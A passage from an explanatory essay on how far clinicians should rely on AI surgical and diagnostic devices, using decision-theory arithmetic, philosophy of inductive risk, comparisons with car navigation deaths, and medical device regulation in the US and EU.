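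Six operations are also too few to establish safety. If the AI caused a serious complication in 39% of operations, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in six. The true risk is surely much lower, since the surgeon wasn't depending on the outlines. In an article written with Marcus, who led the surgery, The Pituitary Foundation acknowledges that the study was not designed to show that AI reduces complications.

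One successful operation can show that the equipment works in a real operating room and keeps up with live video. It can also reveal a fault, since a single outline wrongly drawn over an artery proves that such mistakes happen in practice. The claim to be first also needs qualifying, because Khan and colleagues cite another team that had already used live AI in pituitary surgery, though that system drew boxes around structures instead of tracing them.

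In June, surgeons at St Mark's, a bowel hospital in London, used a different system, Eureka, in an operation to remove part of the bowel of a woman in her sixties. Eureka, developed by surgeons in Japan, colours structures on the live picture, such as nerves in green and connective tissue in turquoise. Surgeons could keep the colours on constantly or have them pulse, according to St Mark's Hospital Foundation's *St Mark's Hospital hosts major milestone for surgical innovation* (2026). Constant colours leave the surgeon with less to operate than a foot pedal does, but they are harder to ignore when they are wrong.

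The surgeon, Kapil Sahnan, said in Hello Rayo's *New AI tool which colour-codes the body during live surgery* (2026) that the tool was "preventing errors and making everything a lot more safe." He also said that work was under way on how to prove that it helps. The second statement describes the evidence better, since neither the hospital nor its foundation has published how often the colours were right.

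Proving that such a system prevents the worst injuries would take a large trial. Suppose surgeons damage a carotid artery in one pituitary operation in 200, and AI guidance halves that. A standard trial would need about 19,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Most pituitary surgeons do only 10 to 20 of these operations a year, according to The Pituitary Foundation, so 100 surgeons would need about 12 years to treat that many. Researchers will probably have to measure something more common, such as how often the surgeon's judgment, the outline and the Doppler reading differ on where the artery is.

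## How the severity of an error changes when reliance is justified

When a surgeon works next to a carotid artery, some errors are much worse than others, and the surgeon can check the device. Neither was true in the earlier example of the hundredth case. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, gives a fairly simple account of what these differences change.

### Acting on an uncertain diagnosis

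In the 1970s, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains the two quantities involved. The net benefit, B, is how much better off a patient with the disease is if treated than if untreated. The net harm, H, is how much worse off a patient without the disease is if treated than if untreated.

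If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. The doctor should treat when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H ÷ (H + B)

Suppose treating a sick patient does nine units of good and treating a healthy one does one unit of harm. Treatment then does more good than harm on average when the chance of disease is above a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Among 100 patients who each have a 15% chance of disease, treating everyone does an average of 135 units of good and 85 of harm. If the chance is 5%, treating everyone does 45 units of good and 95 of harm.

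How sure doctors must be of a diagnosis before treating it varies greatly between treatments. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very probable, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*.

The formula also shows what an alarm can justify. In the earlier screening example, about one alarm in ten was right. That is enough to justify a follow-up scan with a threshold of 2%, but not an operation with a threshold of 60%. In the specialist clinic, where almost nine in ten alarms were right, an alarm would justify either. But a patient there without an alarm still had about a 4% chance of disease, so the doctor should order the scan whatever the device shows and doesn't need to run the device for that decision.

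Doctors can rarely put numbers on B and H. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest starting from the probability instead and calculating (1 − p) ÷ p. This gives how many times as bad under-treating must be as over-treating to justify treatment. At a probability of 20%, that ratio is four. Their example is a 40-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Leaving her untreated would have to be about 16 times as bad as giving her unnecessary antibiotics. They doubt that it is, and recommend waiting.

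### When a check is worth its cost

Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of testing first. According to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a doctor should withhold treatment below one probability, treat without testing above a second, higher one, and test only in between. Similar reasoning tells a clinician when to check a device. It needs four quantities:

- e is the probability that the device is wrong.
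- L is the loss from acting on the error.
- d is the chance that the check catches the error in time.
- c is the cost of the check, including any delay and any trouble from false alarms.

Without a check, the expected loss is e × L. With one, it is c + e × (1 − d) × L, because the clinician always pays for the check and still suffers from the errors it misses. The check pays when

e × d × L > c

Suppose a navigation display is right 99% of the time, and a landmark check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors. The surgeon can express the loss from an error in minutes by asking how much extra operating time would be worth accepting to avoid it. The check is worth doing whenever that loss is greater than 125 minutes.

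| Next step | If the display is wrong | Loss (minutes) | Expected saving (minutes) | Worth a one-minute check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move through an open sinus | The surgeon backs up and tries again | 10 | 0.08 | No |
| Remove bone beneath the brain | Fluid leaks and needs a repair | 1,000 | 8 | Yes |
| Open bone beside the carotid artery | The patient may have a stroke or die | 100,000 | 800 | Yes |

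The same 99% accuracy is good enough for the first step and far too low for the other two.

The surgeon should check the display before each irreversible step, not only at the start of the operation. A check that finds nothing wrong lowers the chance of an error from 1% to about 0.2%, so repeating it immediately would usually add little. But the risk rises again as the operation goes on, because the tracker can slip and tissue can move. If an operation has 20 irreversible steps and each carries a new 1% risk, the chance that the display is wrong for at least one of them is 18%.

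A check that can't detect an error has no value for that error, however severe the injury would be. For example, a landmark check can't reveal a mislabelled artery, so d is zero for that error.

People can also check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models 74 scenarios in which they chose whether to test a partner before relying on it. Skipping the test was the better choice in 32 of them. In one of these, the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by 0.046, but six of the seven models still ran the test. This is weak evidence of how clinicians behave, but the same calculation applies to them. Many of the tests in the study were worth nothing because no result could have changed the decision, as with the screening device in the specialist clinic.

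The rule undervalues checks in one respect, because it counts only their benefit to the case at hand. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who learn how reliable an AI really is only when they verify its answers. Using it without verification gives them a noisier and overly optimistic impression. A clinician who never checks low-stakes outputs may not notice that an update has raised e from 1% to 5%, so occasional random checks can be worthwhile even when the rule doesn't justify them.

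### Why high stakes don't favour the human

Higher stakes do not by themselves mean that a clinician should rely more on human judgement. In the example of the hundredth case, the device made 10 errors in 1,000 patients and the clinician made 100. A check that costs one unit per patient and catches 80% of the device's errors would catch 8 of those 10, at a total cost of 1,000 units.

| Policy for 1,000 patients | Total loss if each error costs 1 | Total loss if each error costs 1,000 |
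|---|---|---|
| Follow the clinician's own judgement | 100 | 100,000 |
| Follow the device without checking | 10 | 10,000 |
| Follow the device but check every output | 1,002 | 3,000 |

Making every error a thousand times worse doesn't change which is the better guide, because the device's total loss is a tenth of the clinician's in both columns. But checking every output changes from very wasteful to the best policy, because the losses from errors grow while the burden of checking stays the same.

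Russell (2017), in *How Much is at Stake for the Pragmatic Encroacher*, illustrates the first half of this result with two pairs of boxes. One box in the first pair contains £1, and one box in the second contains £1,000. In both cases it is rational to pick the box more likely to hold the money, however slight the difference. Russell notes that this assumes choosing a box is the only option. If people could pay £5 to look inside first, and the boxes in each pair were equally likely to hold the money, looking would be worth the price for the £1,000 but not for the £1.

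The result also assumes that the device's errors and the clinician's are equally bad on average. If the clinician's errors were mostly borderline cases while the device sometimes missed large, obvious tumours, each of the device's errors might do 20 units of harm and each of the clinician's only one. The device's 10 errors would then do 200 units of harm and the clinician's 100 errors would do 100, so the clinician would be the better guide despite making ten times as many mistakes. With these error counts, the device stops being the better guide once its average error is more than ten times as bad as the clinician's. A hospital that knows only how many errors each makes can't tell which is the better guide.

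The two possible errors about a single patient can also differ in severity. Suppose a surgeon suspects an artery behind the bone, but the device shows none. At the earlier odds of 11 to 1 in the device's favour, the surgeon has about an 8% chance of being right. If cutting the artery is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary detour, the treatment formula favours the detour whenever the chance of an artery is above about 0.1%. The surgeon should therefore take the detour, even though the device is probably right. The same is true if the device warns of an artery and the surgeon sees no sign of one, even if such warnings are right only 8% of the time. When one error is much worse than the other, it makes sense to heed a credible warning from either the surgeon or the device.

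People do not reliably use AI better when more is at stake. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) asked 52 people online to diagnose an invented bone disease in creatures made of blocks, with advice from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Some participants were told that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus, while the others were told that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50. The second group took longer to make decisions with AI advice but were no more accurate overall, and they made more errors in the cases where the AI was wrong.

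The experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found almost the opposite. Participants asked for AI advice less often when money was at stake, and they were more likely to override it when they received it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, describe a study in which high risk lowered people's stated trust in AI more than their reliance on it. These findings don't show how surgeons behave, since a small bonus is a poor substitute for a patient's life. They also give no reason to expect that serious consequences will make people catch a device's errors when they have no good way to check for them.

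### Do higher stakes require stronger evidence?

Philosophers of science have asked a similar question. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the strength of evidence needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists must make value judgements as part of their work.

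Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that it arises well before the final conclusion, when scientists choose a method or decide how to classify their data. The same applies when developers train a diagnostic device. Gitau points out that experts disagree about which borderline cells in bone marrow are plasma cells, and that labelling each cell by majority vote hides the disagreement. Even before anyone picks a cutoff, counting more borderline cells as plasma cells will probably make the program miss fewer cases of cancer and raise more false alarms.

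The main objection is that scientists should provide the evidence and let others decide how to act on it. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gave the example of a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. That probability might be high enough to vaccinate pet monkeys but not children. Since the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine, no single amount of evidence would be enough to accept it. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them.

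Rudner had already considered this objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability. Douglas adds that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative and never sees many of the choices behind them. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* argues that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey. Steele, however, argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policymakers cannot avoid value judgements in practice.

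For medical devices, Jeffrey seems right about the ideal output. A doctor screening healthy people and a doctor confirming a suspected cancer need different thresholds, and both could use the same program if it gave them a well-calibrated probability. But many devices show only a mark or no mark, which means their developers have already chosen a threshold without knowing the patient or what the doctor will do next. Rudner's point applies to these developers, whether or not it applies to scientists in general.

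### Can the stakes change what a surgeon knows?

Some philosophers argue that the stakes affect knowledge itself. Their standard example comes from Keith DeRose. A man driving past a crowded bank on Friday considers coming back on Saturday. He was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, and it was open. If nothing much depends on it, he says he knows the bank will be open. If an important cheque will bounce unless he deposits his pay in time, he has the same evidence but says he doesn't know, and goes in to make sure.

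In *What's a(t) stake?*, Baumann measures the stakes in such cases as the difference between the outcomes of acting on a belief when it is true and when it is false, multiplied by the probability that it is false. This product is close to e × L in the checking rule.

Jason Stanley and others conclude from cases like these that knowledge depends partly on the stakes. Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, defend this view with the principle that if you know something, you can rely on it. It follows that when higher stakes mean you can no longer rely on a belief, you no longer know it, even though your evidence hasn't changed. They accept this conclusion reluctantly and deny that higher stakes always make it harder to know something.

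*Knowledge, practical adequacy and stakes* (Anderson and Hawthorne, 2019) raises a difficulty for this view. It describes a passenger who isn't sure where a train is going and learns that an attendant will charge $500 to answer the question. It may now be reasonable to board without asking, but it would be bizarre if the fee gave the passenger knowledge of the train's destination. In the checking rule, the fee raises c but doesn't change e. Similarly, hospital staff who are too busy to check a device may be right to skip the check, but they don't know any more than staff on a quiet ward do.

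Weatherson (2024) writes in *Interests* that most philosophers who write on these cases hold that the stakes change what people should do and not what they know. He thinks this view has odd consequences too. Someone who refuses a dangerous bet on the date of a battle would have to say that the battle was in 1415 but might not have been.

He also shows that a risk can be irrational when little is at stake. A player can win $50 by correctly judging whether one of two sentences is true, either "two plus two equals four" or "the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415." Although she has read the date in a good book, choosing the battle would still be irrational, because the sum is safer and she gives up nothing by choosing it. The same follows from the checking rule, since any chance of avoiding a loss is worth taking when c is zero.

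A surgeon doesn't need to settle this debate, because both sides agree that a display good enough for crossing an open sinus may not be good enough for opening bone beside an artery. The majority view fits the arithmetic more simply, since L can rise while e stays the same.

The debate is relevant to what clinicians write down for each other. A radiologist who writes "no bleed" may not know whether the next doctor is considering a painkiller or a clot-dissolving drug, which could be fatal if there is a bleed. As with Jeffrey's vaccine, the report would be more useful if it stated how certain the finding is and whether anyone checked the software's answer.

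### What it costs to refuse a good device

Demanding more evidence before using a device can also kill people. If a hospital refuses a device that would have found a patient's cancer in time, nobody will file an adverse event report about that decision.

This example uses a sepsis alarm that is right 12% of the time, as the Epic Sepsis Model was in the evaluation described earlier. The other numbers are invented. Ignoring a real case until staff notice it by themselves carries a loss of 50 units, giving someone unnecessary antibiotics a loss of 2, and a bedside examination a loss of 0.5. The examination detects 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms.

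| Response to 1,000 alarms | Calculation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them all | 120 × 50 | 6,000 |
| Treat every patient at once | 880 × 2 | 1,760 |
| Examine each patient, then treat if confirmed | 1,000 × 0.5 + 12 × 50 + 88 × 2 | 1,276 |

Although 88% of the alarms are false, ignoring them is by far the worst policy, and examining patients first is the best. But if missing a case of sepsis were twice as bad, at 100 units of harm, examining first would result in 1,876 units, because the examination misses 12 real cases, while treating everyone at once would still result in 1,760. Higher stakes would then be a reason to act on the alarm without waiting for a check. A slow examination would also be a reason to act at once, since delay harms the patients who have sepsis.

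An alarm either sounds or stays silent, so someone must decide in advance how much evidence should trigger it. The hospital is probably better placed to set this cutoff than the developer, because it knows how many nurses are available to respond.

The harm of refusing a device is clearest where no specialist is available. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes in a rural district need an eye examination, and 50 of them have a disease that threatens their sight. A program that reads retinal photographs finds 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 10% of the people without the disease. An eye specialist visits occasionally and can see 200 people. In this example, a missed case counts as 100 units of harm and an unnecessary trip to a distant hospital counts as one, leaving aside what the program and the specialist cost.

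| | Cases missed | Unnecessary trips | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 50 | 0 | 5,000 |
| The specialist sees 200 people at random and makes no mistakes | 40 | 0 | 4,000 |
| The program screens everyone, and those it flags travel to the hospital | 5 | 95 | 595 |

The program does much better than a perfect specialist who sees only a fifth of the patients. Requiring a specialist to confirm every result as a precaution would, in this case, leave 800 people without an examination.

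A wrong "all clear" may be worse than no examination, because the patient may then ignore later symptoms. But for the program to do more harm than no screening, each of its five misses would have to be nearly ten times as bad as an ordinary missed case.

The best arrangement would use both the program and the specialist. The program flags 140 people, and the specialist has time to see all of them, which would avoid the unnecessary trips. Sending the other 860 to the hospital wouldn't be worthwhile. Only about 0.6% of them have the disease, so a trip would save 0.58 units on average but add one.

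All this assumes the program works as well in this district as it did in testing. If the local camera took poor pictures and the program found only half the cases, almost 3% of the people it cleared would have the disease, and checking them would be worth the trip. The specialist could use the spare appointments to examine a random sample of the people the program had cleared. Enough of these examinations would show whether the program was missing more cases than expected.

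## Surgical guidance compared with car navigation

Some surgeons compare their guidance systems to car navigation. Raj Sindwani, a nose and skull-base surgeon at the Cleveland Clinic, tells patients that navigation is "like the GPS on your car" and helps him stay in his lane. *Choosing a Surgical Navigation System that Fits Your ENT Practice* (Saltsgaver) quotes the remark from a 2024 podcast supported by Stryker, which makes one such system. *Surgeons in UK use new tool powered by AI for first time* (Sky News, 2026) reports a similar comparison by Kapil Sahnan, the London surgeon who used the Eureka colouring tool in June 2026. He recalled that his mother planned routes with an A to Z, a printed street atlas, whereas people now use Google Maps and Waze, and he described Eureka as the same kind of navigation applied to surgery.

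Most people follow car navigation without checking it, which is sensible on most trips. Following surgical guidance without checking it is fine for some steps of an operation and dangerous for others.

### Where the comparison holds

The comparison is fairly accurate for sinus surgery. Both systems estimate a position and show it on an existing map, which can go out of date when roads close or tissue moves. In BackTable's *Advanced Navigation Systems for FESS*, the transcript of the same podcast, Sindwani describes drawing a route through the sinuses before the operation and then following it on the endoscope's picture. If a tracked instrument nears a structure he has marked as off limits, the system makes a knocking sound.

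A road map is already tied to fixed coordinates on the earth, while a surgeon has to match the scan to the patient's body before every operation. A phone's location can be several metres off and the app will still show the car on the road, because it assumes that cars drive on roads. A surgical system can't make the same kind of correction, since an instrument might be anywhere. Millions of drivers share one road map, so an error that one of them reports can be fixed for the rest. Only one surgical team uses a patient's scan, so an error in it may go unnoticed until it has misled the surgeon.

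The comparison fits Eureka less well because Eureka colours tissue on live video instead of showing an instrument's position on a stored map. A closer equivalent would be a program that highlighted the kerb on live video of the road. Its picture would always be current, but it could highlight the wrong thing.

The comparison is most likely to mislead patients about the consequences of errors. Nearly everyone has taken a wrong turn because of an app, and the app worked out a new route. A patient could reasonably conclude that an error in surgery also causes nothing worse than a delay. When the podcast's host asked Sindwani whether navigation ever hurts the surgeon, he said it can frustrate and delay. That is probably true of most errors, because the surgeon notices them and stops to investigate, but the TruDi injury reports allege errors that harmed patients.

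Surgeons could be misled too, though Sindwani says a surgeon's judgement should override the machine. He says that an accurate display of the tip lets him "relax a little bit" while a trainee works with a powered shaver in a bloody field. He also uses navigation to settle disagreements with trainees over the anatomy, as long as it is accurate. In both situations, nobody can easily see that the display has shifted.

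### Six differences

The table compares an ordinary car trip with a surgical step near an artery or nerve.

| | Car navigation | Surgical navigation |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is the usual error? | A few minutes' delay | Anything from no harm to a stroke |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, by turning round | No, once the surgeon has cut |
| When does someone notice? | Usually within minutes | Perhaps not until there is blood or fluid |
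| What does a check cost? | A look at the road or a sign | About a minute for a visible landmark, more for a hidden structure |
| Who bears the harm? | The driver and passengers, sometimes other road users | The patient |
| Did that person choose the risk? | The driver did, at least in general terms | The patient agreed to the operation, but not to each decision to trust the screen |

Checking is harder in surgery than in driving, partly because the device's accuracy signals are hard to interpret. After registration, the system Sindwani uses shows a green, yellow or red light based on a number. He advises surgeons to ignore the number once the light is green, because the number is an average, and to do a landmark check before any big decision. Drivers get an equivalent check at every junction without extra effort.

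The last two rows of the table don't appear in the checking rule, but they affect how well people apply it. Drivers who skip a check save their own time and mostly risk their own safety, whereas surgeons who skip one save the team's time and put the risk on a patient who is under anaesthetic and can't object. If a one-minute check would save the patient the equivalent of eight minutes on average, it is clearly worth doing. But someone who gave the patient's losses a tenth of their real weight would value the saving at 0.8 minutes and skip the check. Few surgeons would deliberately reason like this, and they also have their reputations to think of, but the risk of undervaluing the patient's losses is a good reason to make the check a fixed routine instead of leaving the choice to a tired team under time pressure.

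### The same error rate, opposite advice

The checking rule compares the loss a check is expected to prevent with the burden of checking. For the rule to apply to both car navigation and surgical guidance, the loss has to include rare deaths as well as common delays.

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The device is wrong 1% of the time, whether in a car or an operating room. A check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors. A death counts as ten million minutes (about 19 years), and the example ignores any harm other than delay and death.

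| Decision | Chance that an error kills | Average loss per error (minutes) | Expected saving (minutes) | Worth a one-minute check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the next turn in a town | 1 in 100,000 | 110 | 0.9 | No |
| Take an unpaved road through a desert in winter | 1 in 1,000 | 10,010 | 80 | Yes |
| Move an instrument through an open sinus | Almost none | 10 | 0.08 | No |
| Open bone beside the carotid artery | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 800 | Yes |

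At the same error rate, the driver in town should carry on, while the surgeon beside the artery should stop and check. Deaths account for 100 of the 110 minutes in the first row, but an error there is still too unlikely to kill to justify a one-minute check. A glance at the road takes about a second and would be well worth it if it caught the same share of errors.

The need to check a device depends on the particular decision and what would follow if the device were wrong, rather than the industry. In the middle two rows, checking the device matters far more on the desert road than in the open sinus, although the first is driving and the second is surgery.

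### When car navigation kills

People have died after following car navigation, or while looking at it. In *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) searched a database of English-language news stories published from 2010 onwards and found 158 incidents in which a navigation device or app had played a part. Fifty-two people died, in 44 or 45 of the incidents (the paper gives both figures). More than half of the incidents involved no death or serious injury. In one, skiers heading for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, ended up 715 kilometres away in a town called Plagne.

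Like the MAUDE figures, these are counts, not rates. Nobody knows how many trips they came from or how many accidents went unreported in newspapers, and journalists are probably more likely to cover an accident if someone dies.

The types of error are more informative than the totals. Reports about TruDi mostly allege that the screen showed an instrument in the wrong place, but Lin and colleagues found no incident caused by a positioning error. They identified a technical cause in 120 cases, and in 64 of these the map had missing or incorrect information about a road, such as its surface, its width or the height of a bridge above it. The screen showed the car's position correctly, but the road was unsuitable. The nearest equivalent in surgery is a display that tracks the instrument perfectly but fails to label an artery.

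Several of the deaths happened when drivers lost the usual advantages of driving, such as being able to turn round once a mistake became obvious. A Canadian couple in rural Nevada chose the "shortest path" option, which took them onto a barely maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. Another driver, at night, followed an instruction to take the first left at a roundabout. The first left was a freeway exit ramp, and she died after entering it in the wrong direction.

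In other cases the directions may have been good. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents. In five of those, the driver was using a feature that wasn't needed for following the route, such as the zoom. Surgeons watching an overlay can similarly miss something else in plain view.

The question Integra raised about TruDi also applies here, since the devices may have contributed to these crashes or just happened to be switched on. In the crashes Lin and colleagues collected, 57% were single-vehicle collisions, compared with 15% in a representative sample of American crashes, and 42% were collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and overhead bridges, compared with less than 2%. This suggests that the devices contributed, because otherwise the crashes should have looked more like ordinary ones. But reporters are more likely to mention navigation when a lorry is wedged under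 a bridge than when two cars collide at a junction, so the difference may come partly from how the stories were written.

### The collapsed bridge in North Carolina

On September 30, 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from his daughter's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, when he drove off the edge of a bridge that had collapsed in 2013 and drowned. His family alleges in a lawsuit that he was following Google Maps (Schoenbaum, 2023). In September 2020, another resident had used the map's "suggest an edit" feature to tell Google that it was sending drivers over the bridge. An email from that November shows that Google received the warning and was reviewing it, but the family claims that the company took no further action (Schoenbaum, 2023).

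Google's map failed, and so did the safeguards at the bridge, where state troopers found no barriers or warning signs. The highway patrol reportedly blamed vandalism for the missing barriers, according to Straight Arrow's *Family sues Google over man’s death after he followed Maps’ directions*. The family is also suing the landowners.

Checking a second map might have saved Paxson. WCNC Charlotte reviewed a screenshot in which MapQuest, a rival service, showed a gap in the road. If MapQuest already showed the gap that night, it would have revealed the error. But Paxson had no particular reason to check. His home was about four miles from the party, and the turn looked like any other on the screen. Watching the road protects drivers almost everywhere, but it was of little use on an unlit bridge in the rain at 11 p.m.

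Google could have checked the bridge in far less time than its users. If 1,000 drivers a year asked for a route over it and each spent a minute comparing maps, they would spend 1,000 minutes a year. One editor could perhaps have checked it in half an hour. Similarly, when a device's software has the wrong geometry for an instrument, a single correction by the manufacturer protects every later patient.

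The case also complicates the last row of the table of differences. Paxson chose to use the app, much as a patient agrees to an operation, but he didn't know about the error that killed him. The law may treat his conduct differently from a patient's. North Carolina recognises contributory negligence as a defence, according to McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), so Google might argue that Paxson should have seen the danger, which a defendant could hardly argue about an anaesthetised patient.

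The family filed the suit in Wake County Superior Court on September 19, 2023. Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the suit. The family's lawyers, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, allege in *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023) that the map still showed the bridge as passable after Google learned of the death. These accounts date from around the time of the filing, when no court had ruled on the allegations.

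### When medical AI is low-stakes

Many medical AI errors have minor consequences, like a wrong turn while driving. A sonographer can correct a wrong label from Sonio Detect in seconds, and asking a second person to confirm every label would waste time that patients need. If triage software moves a normal head scan to the front of the queue, the radiologist usually loses a few minutes.

But the same programs can make far more serious errors, such as wrongly indicating that a required view is complete or failing to flag a bleed. Calling either program "low-risk" or "high-risk" as a whole would therefore lead users to check some outputs too much or others too little. A hospital would do better to list the decisions each output affects and ask how bad an error would be in each.

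### Do people adjust their trust to the stakes?

People's attitudes to algorithms seem to depend on the stakes. In a study of 1,921 people from 20 countries, those with better statistical literacy tended to trust algorithms more for low-stakes decisions and less for high-stakes ones. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that learning statistics would change anyone's trust. The study also looked at what people think of algorithms, and they may behave differently when using them.

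The behavioural experiments described in the previous section, however, gave conflicting results on whether people follow AI less when more is at stake.

None of this shows how people *should* respond. A nearby artery gives the surgeon a reason to check the navigation display more, or to leave a wider margin if no check is possible, but it doesn't by itself make the display less accurate.

Survey answers about trust are hard to judge because someone who reports less trust in an algorithm for a grave decision may mean either of two things. They may mean that the algorithm is more likely to be wrong, which would be a mistake if it performs as well on grave decisions as on others, though algorithms may do worse on some grave ones. Or they may mean that they wouldn't act on its answer without a check, which is often sensible. When no check is available, a person who thinks the algorithm is more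 likely to be wrong might reject it even if it is the better guide, while a person who only wanted a check could still follow it reluctantly.

People also have to notice that the stakes have changed before they can respond, and car navigation helps little with this. The line on the screen looks the same on a motorway as on a desert track. One woman whose story Lin and colleagues collected drove into a swamp and explained that she didn't know the area, "so I just thought it was okay." A British family mistook a muddy track for a useful shortcut and was stranded there for four days. These stories can't show how often drivers miss such warnings, because drivers who see the mud and turn back don't make the news.

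Unfamiliar places seem to be a particular problem. Of the incidents where Lin and colleagues could tell whether the driver was local, 78% involved people from elsewhere, partly because people use navigation more when they are away from home. But many users were also in places where they were least able to judge the directions. A surgeon who relies on a label because bone hides the artery is in a similar position, but at least knows that the artery makes this step dangerous.

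### Do habits from the car reach the clinic?

Years of good directions from car navigation could plausibly make surgeons less inclined to question surgical guidance, which also shows them an icon on a map. Lapworth and Roberts (2023) offer some support for the general idea in *‘In two-hundred metres, take the next left’*. Drawing on qualitative research into how people use navigation apps, they argue that trust in these tools is partly unconscious and that unexpected events can change it. If so, surgeons might carry over a habit of trust without noticing. But this is a conference abstract about everyday navigation, with no clinical data, so it is very weak evidence about what happens in an operating room.

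The habit also may not survive surgical training, because surgeons see their systems go wrong. Sindwani says they have all had a registration that looked good on the surface but was poor deeper in. He also describes operations that stop for several minutes while the team works out whether to believe the display. Drivers don't learn the same caution from an app that is occasionally slow to detect a traffic jam.

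Patients have no such experience to correct their impressions. For many, the comparison with car navigation may be most of what they know about the system. Researchers could test its effect cheaply by giving one group of patients the GPS comparison and another a plain description that mentions the display can be a few millimetres out. Both groups would then estimate how often errors happen and how serious they can be.

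Researchers could do the same with surgeons before a simulated operation, then shift the display by three millimetres partway through and count how many check a landmark before they cut. Comparing surgeons who use car navigation every day with those who rarely do would be less informative, because the two groups probably also differ in age and training.

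## How regulators and courts match their demands to the risk

A surgeon can weigh the stakes of each decision separately, but a regulator must decide how much evidence to require before knowing which patients doctors will use a device on. A court judges how a doctor used the device after a patient has been harmed. Regulators grade devices by risk under several schemes, and the same device can rank high in one and low in another.

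### Four ways to grade a device

The United States sorts medical devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk), according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington. Most Class I devices can go on sale without FDA review. Class II devices usually need 510(k) clearance, and Class III devices need premarket approval. Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order, with Class I the most serious.

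TruDi, the sinus navigation system, and LumineticsCore, the program that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a specialist, are both in Class II. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* puts all 691 of the AI devices it covers in that class. That can't be quite right, since three of them went through premarket approval, the usual route for Class III. Still, nearly every AI device is in Class II, so a hospital can learn very little from the class about how bad an error could be.

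The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national regulators coordinate their rules, has a finer scheme for software. According to *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, the software's category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output contributes to the decision. Category IV is the highest risk.

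| Patient's condition | Output diagnoses or treats | Output drives care | Output only informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

LumineticsCore makes a diagnosis, and diabetic eye disease is serious, so it belongs in category III. The scheme covers only software that is not part of a hardware device, which strictly excludes TruDi. If we apply it anyway, chronic sinusitis is probably a serious condition at most, and a display that guides the surgeon counts as driving care, so TruDi falls in category II. It therefore ranks below LumineticsCore, although one of its errors could cause a stroke. The scheme grades the seriousness of the patient's illness rather than the harm a wrong output could do, which in sinus surgery can be much worse than the illness.

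Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, the manufacturer estimates the probability and severity of each harm a device could cause. Suppose a navigation display is badly wrong near an artery in one operation in 1,000, and the surgeon acts on it and hits the artery in one in 100 of those cases. That harm then occurs in one operation in 100,000. Suppose also that the eye program misses five cases among every 1,000 people, as in the earlier rural example, and that one in 20 of those patients loses some sight before the next examination. That harm happens to one person in 4,000, so it is 25 times as common as the artery injury but usually less severe.

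The standard leaves the manufacturer to decide which combinations are acceptable. It ranks a safer design as the best remedy, followed by protective measures such as an alarm, and then warnings and instructions. Telling surgeons to check a landmark is therefore the weakest kind of protection, though it may be the best available in the operating room.

The probability of harm depends partly on how people rely on the device. A manufacturer who assumes clinicians will catch nine in ten wrong outputs will calculate a much lower risk than one who assumes they will catch half. The mammography and breast-screening experiments described earlier suggest the second assumption is often more accurate.

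### High-risk AI in Europe

The EU's AI Act has a simpler test. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, AI is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Most AI devices need this assessment, so their makers will have to manage risk, control data quality, keep technical documentation, build in human oversight and logging, and monitor the device after sale.

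Logging could matter a lot for working out what caused an injury, because version 2 of TruDi could not archive patient data. But device makers don't have to meet the logging requirement until August 2028, a year later than first planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the deadline, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by member states.

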